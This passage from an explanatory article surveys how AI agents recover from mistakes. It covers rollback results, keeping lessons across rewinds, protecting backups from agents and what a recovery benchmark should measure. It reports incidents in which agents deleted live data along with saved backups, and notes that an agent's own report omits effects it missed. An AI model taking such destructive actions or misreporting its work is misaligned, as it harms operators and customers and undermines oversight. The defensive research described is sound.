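|---|---|
| Restores context and files, keeps the note | 88% |
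| Leaves the context as it was | 66% |
| Never rewinds | 62% |
| Keeps no note | 51% |
| Leaves the files as they were | 44% |

Restoring the agent's context without undoing its changes to the files was worse than never rewinding. The agent then works from a context that no longer matches the files, much as the restored booking agent has no record of a charge that still stands.

Rewinding without a note was also worse than carrying on. An agent that returns to the moment before its mistake with the same plan and no new information is likely to repeat it. Among the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, faulty plans were common enough that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in only 35. In ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, rollback also helped little without lessons. An ordinary agent succeeded in 68% of tasks, one with only lessons in 70%, one with only rollback in 69%,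 and one with both in 77%.

A lesson can mislead the agent if it describes a situation that the rollback has undone. For example, "The library is now repaired" is false once the files have returned to an earlier state. Yu and colleagues' system therefore keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of why the latest one failed. It leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, which come from the restored snapshot. A lesson that is too broad can also rule out an approach that failed only because of conditions at the time. To prevent this, the system stores the explanation with those conditions and replaces it after each rollback.

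### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

Rewinding doesn't work if the agent's mistake also destroys the snapshots. Zhuang and colleagues keep theirs outside the agent's working folder, so the snapshots survive if the agent empties it. However, if the folder is a git repository, rewinding restores the current files but not any repository history the agent has deleted.

The agent destroyed saved copies along with the live data in the September deletion and, by the founder's account, at PocketOS. Moving backups to another folder or volume doesn't protect them if the agent's credentials work there too. The agent should hold no credential that can delete or overwrite backups. A backup service that delays every deletion by some days also gives people time to notice a mistake. The record of committed effects needs the same protection.

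The age of a backup also matters. PocketOS was at first missing three months of bookings, but with a usable daily backup it would have been missing only one day. Operators also need to practise restoring backups so that they find broken ones before a loss. The broadcaster TV4 discovered that its backup was broken only after it had lost data.

### What a test of recovery should measure

Few agents have any means of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions. It found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them (6%), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that can only revert the agent's own stored facts, and reversing effects on outside services is even rarer. The survey is not exhaustive. According to the survey, AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an agent's action was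 correct, but not whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong one. The later benchmarks by Sah and colleagues and by Li begin to fill that gap, mainly for duplicated and missing effects.

A fuller test would report how long the agent takes to notice the mistake, what share of the unwanted effects it finds, what share it reverses or offsets, and how much harm remains.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented numbers to show why quick detection and repair matter. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the chance of repair is 25% per step, so that an error lasts about three steps on average, about 60% survive. Real agents often miss the error altogether. In CUA-Recovery, a benchmark the researchers cite, agents start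 from 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error, and they recognise it at most 44% of the time.

The booking agent left five unwanted effects: the reservation, the charge, the calendar entry and two emails. Suppose it notices the wrong date four steps after the charge and finds every effect except the email to the host. It deletes the calendar entry, refunds the charge and sends the customer a correction, but the hotel refuses to cancel. The agent has found 80% of the effects and offset 60%. The company still owes $300 for the room, and the host still expects a visitor on the wrong day. If the agent had cancelled the room but failed to delete the calendar entry, it would also have offset 60%, but with almost no harm to anyone, so the test has to report the remaining harm separately. The test also has to take its list of effects from the services' records, because the agent's report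 will omit any effect it missed.
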